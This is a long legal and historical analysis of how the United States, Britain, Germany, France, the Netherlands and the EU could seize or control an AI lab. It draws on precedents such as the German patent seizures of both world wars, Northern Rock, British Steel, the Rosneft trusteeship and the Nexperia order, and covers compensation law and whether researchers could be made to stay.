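Before the First World War, German firms supplied nearly all the synthetic dyes and drugs that Americans used. The war cut off those imports. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act on 6 October 1917, six months after it declared war on Germany. The Act let a government official, the Alien Property Custodian, take charge of enemy-owned property in the country. President Wilson appointed A. Mitchell Palmer, a former congressman, as Custodian.

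Under the original Act, an American company could apply to the Federal Trade Commission for a license to use a German patent, and a court would set the royalty after the war. Companies disliked the uncertainty, and the commission granted only 76 licenses, according to *Enemy Patents*, which Sargeant and Creamer of the Custodian's staff wrote during the Second World War.

Congress amended the Act in March 1918 to let the Custodian sell enemy property as if he owned it, and again on 4 November, a week before the armistice, to let him seize patents outright. The government took about 12,300 patents, nearly all after the armistice.

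Palmer sold Bayer's American business, including its patents, to an American drug company for more than $5 million. In February 1919 his office arranged the creation of the Chemical Foundation, a Delaware corporation that would buy most of the chemical patents and license them to any qualified American company on equal terms. Chemical firms funded it, but five trustees chosen under Palmer's direction cast all the votes, and dividends could not exceed 6 percent a year.

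The Foundation paid $271,850. Counts of the patents it bought range from about 4,500 to 5,100, so it paid about $53 to $60 per patent, or less if part of the price was for the trademarks and copyrights in the sale. Critics valued the patents at $10 million, according to White's *U.S. Alien Property Custodian Patent Documents* (2007). They also objected that Francis Garvan, who had succeeded Palmer as Custodian, was the Foundation's president and so acted for both the seller and the buyer.

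### Enemy owners in court

Max Stoehr, an American citizen, sued to recover 14,900 shares in a New Jersey textile company that the Custodian had seized as German property. He said they belonged to a New York company in which he held stock. That company had supposedly bought the shares, worth about $5 million, from a German firm about six weeks before the United States entered the war. The initial payment of $5,000 existed only as a bookkeeping entry.

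In *Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921), the Supreme Court found that the German firm still owned the shares. It traced the Trading with the Enemy Act to Congress's power to declare war and make rules about captures. The Court held that officials could seize property they believed an enemy owned without a judge's permission, because anyone who wasn't an enemy could sue at once to get it back and the government had to hold it until the court decided.

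A later administration went to court to undo the patent sale, claiming that chemical manufacturers had conspired to get the patents at nominal prices. Two lower courts found no fraud, and in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sale. It held that Congress could confiscate enemy property without paying for it, so the former owners could not object to the price. The 1918 amendment let the president approve a private sale if he gave public-interest reasons, and the Court would not second-guess them. Garvan's two jobs did not invalidate the sale either, because he had no financial interest in the Foundation and the government had created it to carry out its own policy.

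An AI lab could quote one passage of that opinion against the government. The Court assumed that the prices were far below the patents' value, and that they would not have been just compensation if the owners had not been enemies. The American owners of a lab are in exactly that position. The Trading with the Enemy Act would not reach their property anyway, and since 1977 a president has been able to invoke its main emergency powers only in wartime. (The vesting clause in IEEPA, which is likewise limited to foreign owners, is narrower still.)

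### The Second World War

Officials acted faster after Pearl Harbor. Franklin Roosevelt revived the Custodian's office in March 1942 and announced the next month that the government would keep enemy patents permanently. By 1952 the government had taken 46,244 patents and patent applications. According to White, 12,595 of these, more than a quarter, came from residents of countries that Germany or Japan had occupied, including 7,897 from France. Officials feared that the occupiers would force those owners to sign their patents over.

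An American company could pay $15 to license a formerly enemy-owned patent until it expired. The Custodian at first planned to license patents from occupied countries without royalties during the war too, but he introduced royalties after their governments in exile objected. He also published about 3,000 pending patent applications, which the patent office then normally kept secret, and sent a library of patents around the country.

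By November 1944 the office had issued 1,100 licenses covering 8,181 patents. Sargeant and Creamer report that, in a sample of more than 400 licensed patents, companies had put 21 percent into production and were doing research on another 56 percent. Even these figures, which come from the people who ran the program, suggest that most of the patents the government took produced nothing during the war.

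The Custodian also took over whole companies, such as General Aniline & Film, which supplied 90 percent of the khaki dye for American uniforms. The company had about 3,900 employees and kept its own patents. The American subsidiary of the German drug company Schering also kept operating, under managers and directors the Custodian had approved. A government that takes over an operating company gets employees who already know how to use its technology, for as long as they stay.

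### Did the licenses help?

*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) measured what American inventors did after the First World War seizures. The Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of its patents to 326 American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* gives a later, higher count of 1,246 licensed out of 4,706 confiscated. On either count, most of the patents were not licensed.

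The patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena studied 7,248 subclasses in organic chemistry, 336 of which contained at least one licensed German patent. Using nearly 130,000 patents from 1875 to 1939, they compared the growth of patenting by American inventors in those 336 subclasses with that in the others. Tariffs and better chemistry teaching helped the whole industry, so they would not explain why invention grew faster in the subclasses with licenses.

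Americans received about 0.15 more patents a year in a subclass with a license, compared with an average of 0.62, and Moser and Voena put the overall increase at about 20 percent. But the increase became clear only in patents granted from 1927 and reached full strength after 1931. Since patents took about three years to grant, inventors were filing many more applications by the end of the 1920s, six to nine years after most of the licenses.

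The firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore checked French inventors, who could not get licenses, and found no similar increase in the same fields. The size of the effect is less certain. When they counted only each patent's main subclass, the increase in subclasses with a license fell to 8 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, though each additional license still had a measurable effect.

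In their figures, licenses held by Du Pont, the American chemical company, raised its patenting about four times as much as licenses held by other firms in the same field. This fits the idea that the licenses helped because chemists learned by making the products, although Du Pont may have chosen licenses that suited its existing research.

### What the patents left out

Palmer cared about more than the patents' commercial value, and in a 1919 magazine article he stressed the scientific talent and know-how behind them, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026). But the German companies had written their patents to reveal as little as possible. BASF described the equipment, temperatures and pressures for its ammonia process but left out the details of the catalysts. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process.

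Buying the machines did not give firms the know-how to use them. The Winthrop Chemical Company had Bayer's production equipment as well as its patents, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The government had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the plant. Du Pont also had trouble making indigo, and its first batches came out green.

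Scholars use the term tacit knowledge for skill that people acquire by doing the work and may never have written down. In *Creating a Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry in the United States, 1914-1930*, Steen writes that managers often reported needing extra time to learn details such as stirring a vat five revolutions a minute faster. She concludes that technical knowledge remained the industry's largest hurdle throughout the 1920s, even though high tariffs and the confiscated patents protected the industry.

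Companies looked for people who already had the knowledge. Many worked for the American importers of German dyes, whose business had collapsed. *Confiscated commerce* (Steen, 1995) found that many of these skilled employees moved to the new American manufacturers. Du Pont also recruited chemists from Bayer in Germany. According to *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*, a prosecutor in Cologne obtained warrants accusing four of them of betraying commercial secrets, and Dutch officials stopped a trunk of documents and drawings at the border. Two of the men, Joseph Flachslander and Otto Runge, reached the United States. Flachslander denied bringing any papers and said his contract with Bayer had expired.

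*German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans* reported that Du Pont said it had hired the two men to interpret the seized patents, many of which "only a German chemist" could put to practical use. The company had a reason to say this, because the alternative explanation was theft. But its account agrees with the failures at Winthrop and with Steen's evidence.

Historians disagree about how much the policy achieved. O'Reilly (2015), reviewing Kathryn Steen's *The American Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry*, writes that the German firms used their superior knowledge to return to the American market and had recovered everything within a decade. Steen is more favorable, arguing that the United States never matched Germany in dyes but that the effort trained chemists who later succeeded with plastics and synthetic fibers. Her view fits Moser and Voena's results better, since the benefits they measured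 came slowly and in new inventions.

### From dyes to models

A lab's written methods would probably be worth more to the government than the German patents were. BASF wrote its patents for competitors to read, while a lab's engineers write code and notes for colleagues who have to use them. The government could also run the training code and see what it does. But the files may not show why the team abandoned an earlier approach, or how experienced engineers can tell that a training run is going wrong before it has wasted a month of computing. New staff would have to relearn some of this through expensive mistakes.

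The comparison fails for the weights, because the government could run a finished model without its makers and have a working product on the first day, whereas Winthrop could not make Bayer's drugs without people who knew the process. A capable model might also help newcomers understand the lab's code, a kind of help that dye patents could not provide, but nobody has tested how far this would replace the original team.

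A government that wanted only today's model could therefore manage without most of the staff. A joint project to train larger models would need many of them to stay, particularly because a lead of a few months matters much more in AI than it did in dyes. The seizure would be nearly worthless if the project took six years to catch up.

The effect of seizure on the people who made the technology is harder to predict. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany rose by 28 percent in the fields where American firms had received licenses, so losing patents abroad apparently did not discourage German inventors. But the German companies kept their laboratories, staff and home market. An American lab might lose all three, and its investors would have good reason to expect the government to seize the next model too.

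### Can the government make researchers stay?

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, also forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has long applied it to people who sign a contract and then change their minds. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), a farm worker took a $15 advance on a year's work and left after little more than a month. Alabama treated leaving without repaying the money as evidence of fraud, and the Court struck down the law because it used the threat of prison to keep people at work. In a 1944 case, Justice Jackson wrote that a worker's defense against bad treatment is "the right to change employers".

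Most American employees can quit whenever they like. If a researcher broke a three-year contract, a court might award the lab damages but would not order her back to work. The Thirteenth Amendment has no exception for well-paid people or for work the country badly needs.

The priority power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) covers contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment". Those words do not appear in the allocation power, which covers "services". The Act defines services to include "any effort" needed to develop critical technology, so a government lawyer might argue that the president could assign researchers as presidents once assigned aluminum. A judge would almost certainly reject the argument, because courts avoid interpretations that would make a statute unconstitutional.

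Taking over the lab would give the government slightly more power, since it could then act as the employer. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 made it a crime to encourage a strike at a plant the government had seized, but it expressly exempted anyone who merely stopped work. After coal miners struck at government-operated mines in 1946, the Supreme Court upheld heavy fines on their union and its leader. But nobody could have prosecuted a miner who simply took another job. Federal employees today may not strike either, but they may resign.

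Researchers could use that freedom together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. If a seized lab's staff made the same threat, officials might persuade a judge that it was an illegal strike, but such a ruling would not stop people from resigning individually.

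### Drafting engineers

Conscription is the main exception to the rule against forced work. The Supreme Court held in 1918 that military service is a citizen's duty and not involuntary servitude. But the power to draft people expired in 1973, so a president would need a new law from Congress to use conscription. The current registration system would be a poor starting point because it covers only men aged 18 to 25, and many of a lab's most valuable researchers are women or older men.

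Congress has drafted people for their skills before. A 1950 law let the army call up doctors and dentists well above the usual draft age. One of them, Stanley Orloff, refused to say whether he had been a Communist. The army would not make him an officer, and he asked the courts to release him. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Supreme Court agreed that the army had to use a drafted doctor for medical work but refused to review his particular duties or order his release. Congress could write a similar law for AI engineers, and the precedent suggests that judges would leave their assignments to the army.

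The army also assigned ordinary draftees with scientific training to the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and many of them worked beside civilians who had joined by choice. Drafting an entire research team against its will would be very different. An officer can order an engineer to report for work and have him court-martialed if he refuses, but may be unable to tell whether the engineer missed a flaw in the code or chose not to mention it.

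Congress might prefer to conscript researchers for civilian work at their lab instead of military service. Roosevelt asked for a national service law in January 1944 that would have made nearly every able-bodied adult available for essential work. Congress never enacted it, so no court decided whether it would have violated the Thirteenth Amendment. The government would compare such a law to the draft. A researcher would answer that the exception to the amendment's ban on involuntary servitude covers duties citizens owe to the state, such as military and jury service, and not a job at a company.

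### Rivals, visas and clearances

The government might settle for keeping researchers away from rivals. Non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor, would be of little help in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state refuses to enforce nearly all of them, including those signed elsewhere. Many other states still enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas set the rule aside and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. Congress could override California's law for AI researchers, but the government would still lose a researcher's skills if she retired or changed fields.

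Trade secret law protects files and specific methods but leaves people fairly free to change jobs. Under the federal statute, a judge cannot bar someone from taking a new job, and can restrict their work there only on evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, not merely because of what they know. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government is a serious crime, but using general experience from an old job, which includes much tacit knowledge, is not.

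Foreign researchers are easier to pressure because many hold visas that depend on their employer. After losing a job, a worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Officials could use that deadline to persuade people to stay at a seized lab. But a researcher who refused might have to leave the country, taking her knowledge with her.

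The United States made a well-known mistake of this kind with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 officials withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist ties. When he decided to go home, they detained him and then barred him from leaving until 1955. He went on to lead China's missile program. Regulations still allow officials to stop a foreigner from leaving if they think he is likely to disclose defense information. Officials can also revoke an American's passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). They apply these powers case by case, and the powers are much milder than China's travel limits on some AI researchers.

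Security clearance requirements could also keep researchers from continuing their work. If the government classified a seized lab's work, the lab's foreign staff would normally lose access, much as Anthropic's foreign employees briefly lost access to two of its models under the export controls of June 2026. Officials can give a non-citizen limited access if he has a rare skill they urgently need, but this exception would be hard to apply to a large part of a research team. American researchers would have to apply for clearances and wait, perhaps for months, and any of them could decline to apply.

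The government would then have to rely on persuasion and money to keep staff. Many researchers at AI labs receive much of their pay in shares that they earn over several years, which gives them a reason to stay. If the government took all of a lab's shares without offering staff something of similar value, it would remove their main financial reason to stay as soon as it took control.

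## What could the United Kingdom and European states do?

The British Parliament could nationalize an AI developer in less than a week, and no British court could strike down the act. Germany's and France's written constitutions allow nationalization but require compensation, and EU members must also follow single-market rules. In practice, each government can seize only what is within its jurisdiction. For example, Google DeepMind, Britain's best-known lab, has an American parent and does much of its computing in the United States.

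### Nationalizing by act of Parliament

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, suffered a run in September 2007, and public loans kept it open through the winter. On 17 February 2008 the chancellor, Alistair Darling, announced that the state would take it over. The Banking (Special Provisions) Act became law on 21 February, and the Treasury took all the shares the next day. For one year, the act let the Treasury transfer the shares or property of any deposit-taking bank by order, to protect either the financial system or public money already lent.

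The act also required the valuer who set the compensation to assume that the state had withdrawn its support and would give no more, and a later order required him to treat the bank as insolvent. On those assumptions the shares were worth nothing. Shareholders argued that the bank had been sound but short of cash. They lost in the English courts, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint as inadmissible in *Grainger v. United Kingdom*. A lab that depended on public loans would be in a similar position, but one with willing private investors could show that its shares had a market price.

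Parliament moved even faster over British Steel, whose Chinese owner, Jingye, had warned that it might close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The business secretary presented a bill to the House of Commons on Saturday 12 April 2025 (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 2025), and it became law the same day.

The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets ministers direct how a steel company in England uses assets that might otherwise fall idle. If the company disobeys, officials may enter the site, by force if necessary, and run it. Jingye kept ownership of British Steel, so the government gained control without nationalizing the company. A similar act for AI could let ministers keep a model in service, or stop a training run, without buying the lab.

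### British Steel since July 2026

The government took ownership under a second law. Ministers introduced the bill on 14 May 2026, and it received royal assent on 15 July, according to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026). They signed the company's transfer regulations the same day, and the transfer took effect on 16 July.

Parliament did not see those regulations before they came into force. Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026) reports that the junior business minister, Blair McDougall, apologized and said commercial and diplomatic sensitivities had made it necessary to act outside working hours. A government taking over an AI lab would have an even stronger reason for secrecy, because the lab could send its files abroad overnight. A bill that spends two months in Parliament would give the lab plenty of warning, so the four-day timetable of 2008 would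 suit the takeover of an AI lab much better.

According to a summary by the steelworkers' union Community, a minister must be satisfied that nationalization serves economic resilience, national security or critical infrastructure before using the act. Nationalizing an AI lab could serve any of these purposes, but the act covers only steel companies.

The state now owns British Steel, but the compensation has not been settled. McDougall told MPs that an independent valuer would decide how much was due and that it "could be nil". According to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, the House of Lords added provisions to ensure that the valuer considers environmental and safety liabilities. These can only lower the figure. The government planned to set the compensation rules by regulation in the autumn, according to SteelOrbis' *UK government nationalizes British Steel to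 safeguard domestic steelmaking*.

Jingye had bought British Steel in March 2020 for about £53 million. In June 2026, before the transfer, it opened consultations with Britain under an investment treaty (China Economic Review, 2026, *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover*). In August it again demanded "adequate compensation" for all its losses (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

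Running the steelworks may cost the state more than buying it. The National Audit Office put the cost at about £1.3 million a day, according to Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership*. That comes to about £475 million a year, nine times what Jingye paid. An AI lab's computing bills could be far higher.

### Challenging the takeover in court

A company can ask a British judge to declare that an act of Parliament breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, but the judge cannot strike the act down. According to the Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?*, the declaration puts pressure on the government to change the law, and if the government does nothing, the company can go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

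Regulations and ministerial decisions are easier to challenge than acts of Parliament. Judges can overturn them if a minister exceeded their powers, acted irrationally or followed an unfair procedure. The Institute for Government notes that emergency acts often leave important details to ministers, including which assets the state will take and what it will pay. A lab would focus its lawsuit on those details. Parliament could make a challenge harder by naming the company and the assets in the act itself, but an act written over a weekend might well miss something, such as a copy of the weights held by a sister company.

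### Powers already in force

Ministers could use three existing laws without waiting for Parliament to pass a new one.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers the strongest powers. In an emergency, they can make regulations that requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation", but only if the need is urgent and existing law may be too slow or too weak. An emergency means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. An AI-driven attack that cut off electricity would probably qualify, but a foreign spy's theft of model weights probably would not, unless it was part of a war or threatened serious damage to human welfare or the environment.

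Parliament must approve emergency regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. They can't ban strikes or conscript anyone for military service. Courts can overturn them for breaching human rights, so confiscating property without compensation would be risky even though the act's wording allows it. The government might use this law to hold a data center for a month, but it would need an act of Parliament to keep it.

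The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review takeovers and transfers of assets, expressly including source code, algorithms and trade secrets. They can block a deal, attach conditions or undo one that has already happened. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech, to sell at least 86 percent of a Welsh chip factory it had bought the year before. But the act applies only when someone gains control of a company or asset. Ministers cannot use it against a lab that keeps its owners and transfers nothing, and it does not let the state take ownership of the business.

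The Patents Act 1977 lets a government department use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's consent, in return for payment. The patent office can also forbid publication of a patent application if publishing it might harm national security. Both powers have the same gaps as their American counterparts.

### The royal prerogative

Ministers also hold some powers that come from the Crown rather than from statute. In 1982 the government used this royal prerogative to requisition merchant ships for the Falklands War. A government that wanted to requisition an AI lab in wartime might claim the same power, and its limits would depend on two House of Lords cases.

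In 1916 the army took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house staff of the Royal Flying Corps. The government offered the owners a discretionary payment but claimed that, under the royal prerogative, they had no right to compensation. The Defence Act 1842 already let the army take land if it paid compensation. In *Attorney-General v. De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords held that the Crown could not use the prerogative to avoid conditions that Parliament had set for the same power. Justice Jackson made much the same point about Truman's seizure of the steel mills three decades later. An AI lab could argue that the Civil Contingencies Act now governs emergency requisition, so ministers must accept its time limits. No court has decided whether that act displaces the prerogative in wartime.

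The second case arose after British forces blew up oil installations near Rangoon in 1942 to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. In *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords ruled three to two that the government owed the owners compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the claim retroactively.

The War Damage Act 1965 covers only damage and destruction in war. If British soldiers wiped a lab's servers to stop an enemy from capturing its weights, the lab would have no common-law claim to payment. If they took a copy for the government's own use, the principle from *Burmah Oil* would still support a claim.

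### The price under the European Convention

In every country discussed here, the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state take property only in the public interest and under a clear law. The Convention's property clause does not mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that a state taking property must normally pay "an amount reasonably related to its value".

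The leading case on nationalization is the European Court of Human Rights' *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986). In 1977 Britain nationalized 31 aircraft and shipbuilding companies. It valued their shares based on the six months ending 28 February 1974, when an election brought Labour to power, because the prospect of nationalization might have distorted later prices. The owners got no compensation for growth over the next three years or for inflation before the transfer. They also got no premium for control of a whole company, which they said averaged 34 percent in takeovers at the time. The next government called the terms "grossly unfair" to some companies but kept them.

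The court found no violation. It held that the Convention does not always guarantee full market value, because economic reform or greater social justice may justify paying less. It also accepted that valuing a whole industry is harder than valuing a plot of land, and said it would respect a legislature's judgment unless that judgment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

This protection is much weaker than the one the Fifth Amendment gives American owners. An AI lab's owners could lose far more from an old valuation date than the shipbuilders' owners did, because a lab's value can multiply in a year. The court accepted the British formula partly because it applied to a whole industry and because three years of parliamentary debate had caused the delay. A formula written for one lab, with a valuation date chosen to lower the price, would be harder to defend.

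The Convention also requires states to follow "the general principles of international law" when they take property, and the court held that those principles protect only foreigners. It reasoned that foreigners usually have no vote in the elections that lead to nationalization, and that a state may ask its own citizens to bear a greater share of the cost. An American parent company could therefore argue for more generous compensation than a British one would get.

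### Germany

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows expropriation for the public good. The law that authorizes it must also set the kind and extent of compensation, and the amount must fairly balance the interests of the public and the owner. If the law leaves compensation out, the expropriation is invalid. German officials therefore can't take property first and leave a court to determine the compensation later, as an American president might.

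Article 15 goes further by letting the legislature transfer land, natural resources and "means of production" to public ownership, again with compensation. Germany had never used the article when Berlin residents voted in September 2021 for the city to socialize the homes of large landlords. Lawyers disagree about whether "means of production" covers service businesses, so a chip factory would fit more easily than an AI developer, with a data center somewhere in between.

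In practice, the German government has found it more useful to control a company temporarily without taking ownership of it. Two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, held about 12 percent of the country's refining capacity. After Russia invaded Ukraine, banks, insurers and suppliers began to end their dealings with them. In September 2022 the government put both subsidiaries under the trusteeship of the federal energy regulator, using the Energy Security Act of 1975, which it had strengthened that May. The regulator could then replace managers and give orders to the business, while Rosneft kept its shares.

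Rosneft sued, arguing among other things that it had received no hearing and that the trusteeship amounted to expropriation. In March 2023 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the trusteeship. It found a real danger to fuel supplies and accepted that a hearing might have given Rosneft time to move assets out of reach. It also held that the trusteeship was not an expropriation, because it was temporary and left the shares with their owner. The government has since renewed the trusteeship repeatedly, and each six-month extension weakens the argument that it is temporary.

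Trusteeship under Germany's Energy Security Act is a good model for a government that fears an AI lab's owner more than the lab itself. Officials would immediately gain control of the lab's managers, staff and contracts without paying for the shares. But the Act covers only energy companies, so Germany would first have to pass a similar law for AI.

### France

France's Socialist government tested the constitutional limits in 1981 with a bill to nationalize five industrial groups, two financial companies and dozens of banks. On 16 January 1982, the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect, accepted that Parliament could decide these nationalizations were necessary and said it would intervene only if Parliament had made an obvious error.

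The Council nevertheless blocked the bill over compensation. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, which is part of the French constitution, requires "just and prior" compensation. The Council objected that the government's formula relied on average share prices from 1978 to 1980 and ignored the inflation since then. Parliament wrote a more generous formula, and the Council approved it on 11 February. Four years later, in *Lithgow*, the Strasbourg court accepted a British formula that also relied on past average share prices and ignored later inflation, so French owners may do better under their own constitution than under the Convention.

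France rewrote its law on emergency requisitions in August 2023. The cabinet can now requisition people, companies, goods and services by decree when there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, the protection of the population or the country's territory. Defense commitments to other countries can also justify a decree, which could matter to an alliance of AI powers. Officials must show that no other adequate means are available in time.

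This law goes well beyond anything an American president could use on an AI lab, since it covers services as well as goods and applies even if the company has not refused an order. It also lets the government compel individuals to work, which the Thirteenth Amendment would probably prevent in the United States. The European Convention bans forced labor except in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. The risk of France merely falling behind in AI would be hard to fit into that exception, although the word "foreseeable" in the French law gives the government some leeway. Requisition is temporary, so it would not give France ownership of a lab.

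### The Nexperia order

A government can take control of a technology company without a new law, as the Netherlands did with Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker that Britain had forced to sell the Welsh factory. Nexperia's chips go mainly into cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no government had used before. He kept the order secret until it leaked on 12 October, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025).

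The order let Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or its future in Europe, while ordinary production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He said in a later letter to parliament that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been moving equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company he owned. The 1952 act concerns supplies of goods, but Karremans was also trying to keep know-how in Europe. An AI lab could dispute whether its weights are goods, and no Dutch court has ruled on how far the act extends.

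China retaliated in October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers including Honda had to stop some production. Beijing lifted the ban after the American and Chinese presidents met at the end of the month. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, citing constructive talks with China, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* notes that Nexperia still had to inform him of certain transfers.

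A court has had a more lasting effect on the company than the minister has. Nexperia's own managers had taken their complaint to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which handles disputes over how companies are run. In October 2025 the chamber suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under independent management. On 11 February 2026 it kept his suspension in force and ordered an investigation, citing a badly handled conflict of interest and a change of strategy without internal consultation, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The judges said their ruling did not concern whether the minister had been right to intervene, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

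The dispute has since spread to other courts. In May Wingtech announced a claim of about €1 billion in Guangdong, China, and on 3 November Nexperia said it was suing Wingtech and Zhang for damages in the Netherlands, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

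The Dutch state and courts gained control of Nexperia's headquarters in days, but a year later the company was still split. The head office had accused the Chinese unit of ignoring its instructions, and the Chinese unit had accused the head office of withholding silicon wafers the unit needed. A government that took over an AI lab with a large foreign branch should expect a similar split. The foreign branch could also keep running its copy of the model without supplies from headquarters, whereas Nexperia's Chinese plant needed new wafers.

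### What EU law allows

Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves each member state free to choose between public and private ownership. France could therefore nationalize a lab without needing EU permission to own it. Italy nationalized its electricity industry in 1962, and in the dispute that followed, *Costa v. ENEL* (1964), the European Court of Justice declared that EU law takes priority over national law.

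Owning a company does not exempt a government from the other treaty rules. In *Essent* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a Dutch ban on private ownership of energy networks fell within the freedom that Article 345 protects, but that the Netherlands still had to justify the ban's effect on cross-border investment. A genuine and serious threat to public security can justify such restrictions, but the court applies this test strictly. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), it ruled that protecting local supplies of gravel and sand did not justify Hungary's decision to stop an EU company with foreign owners from buying a quarry. Advanced AI is far more plausibly a security matter than supplies of gravel and sand, but a government would still need evidence about the particular lab.

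Under EU state aid rules, a government generally needs the European Commission's approval before it invests on terms that no private investor would accept or pays shareholders more than their property is worth. An exception in Article 346 lets states protect essential security interests connected with arms and other war material. A model built for targeting weapons might qualify, but a general chatbot that soldiers also use probably would not.

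The EU itself cannot nationalize a lab. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, examine the model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. These powers let the Commission direct companies, including American ones, but give the EU no right to the model's weights.

### Google DeepMind and Mistral

Britain and France each have a well-known AI developer, but they could not get equally far with their powers.

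| Asset | Google DeepMind in Britain | Mistral in France |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | An act could transfer the British company, but not its parent, Alphabet | A law could transfer the whole company |
| Weights | Google probably owns those of its main models and can store them abroad | Mistral owns them and has published many |
| Computers | Google's data centers in Britain | Machines in France, with separate orders for rented ones |
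| Staff | The London staff could resign | Staff could resign unless the government requisitioned them |

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but the London business is still an English company, and Parliament could transfer its shares to the Treasury as it did with Northern Rock. The Treasury would then own the company's employment contracts, its equipment and whatever code and patents it holds. Its accounts have shown that most of its income comes from research for other parts of Alphabet. If Alphabet stopped paying for that research, the British government would immediately have to pay the salaries of some of the world's most highly paid researchers.

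Teams in Britain and California develop Gemini, Google's main family of models, and train it on Google's own chips. Contracts within the corporate group probably give Google the rights to their work. British officials could order the London staff to download the weights, but managers in California might cut off access before they could comply. The US government could also use export controls to forbid the transfer.

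An American court would give little effect to a British law seizing property in the United States. In *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965), a federal appeals court refused to let Iraq's new government collect the late king's assets in New York under a confiscation decree. It held that American courts need not honor a foreign state's seizure of property in the United States if the seizure conflicts with American policy. Alphabet would cite that case if Britain claimed model weights stored in Iowa.

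Google has computers in Britain, including a data center at Waltham Cross, north of London, that it opened in September 2025. Parliament could take control of those machines with a law modeled on the 2025 steel act, or ministers could hold them briefly in an emergency. This would give the government valuable chips and perhaps some copies of the weights used to serve British customers. Encryption might make those copies useless without keys held in the United States.

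The National Security and Investment Act would not help much, because it covers only deals made since November 2020. Ministers could still review a new transfer, for example if DeepMind assigned an important algorithm to an affiliate abroad. A British government that wanted lasting access to Gemini would probably achieve more by negotiating an agreement with Google and Washington than through nationalization.

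Mistral would be much easier for France to take over. Its headquarters are in Paris, and its founders and many of its researchers work there. The company has also been equipping its own data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of the city, so French officials could take control of more of the computers it uses than in its early years, when it mainly rented them.

The main legal dispute would be over the price. In September 2025 investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of it for €1.3 billion. If France had nationalized Mistral that month and used a valuation date as old as the one in *Lithgow*, the date would have fallen before the company was founded in April 2023. The Constitutional Council would almost certainly insist on a recent price. Opposition members of Parliament could ask it to review the law, and it would normally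 have a month to rule, or eight days if the government declared the matter urgent. Mistral's investors, unlike Northern Rock's shareholders, would therefore have a real chance of stopping a bad compensation formula before the takeover.

ASML could also bring a claim under EU law, since it is a Dutch company investing in France. Article 345 TFEU would protect France's decision to nationalize, and treating French and foreign shareholders equally would protect most of how France carried it out. France's defense would be weaker if it gave French investors better terms or took only the foreign investors' shares.

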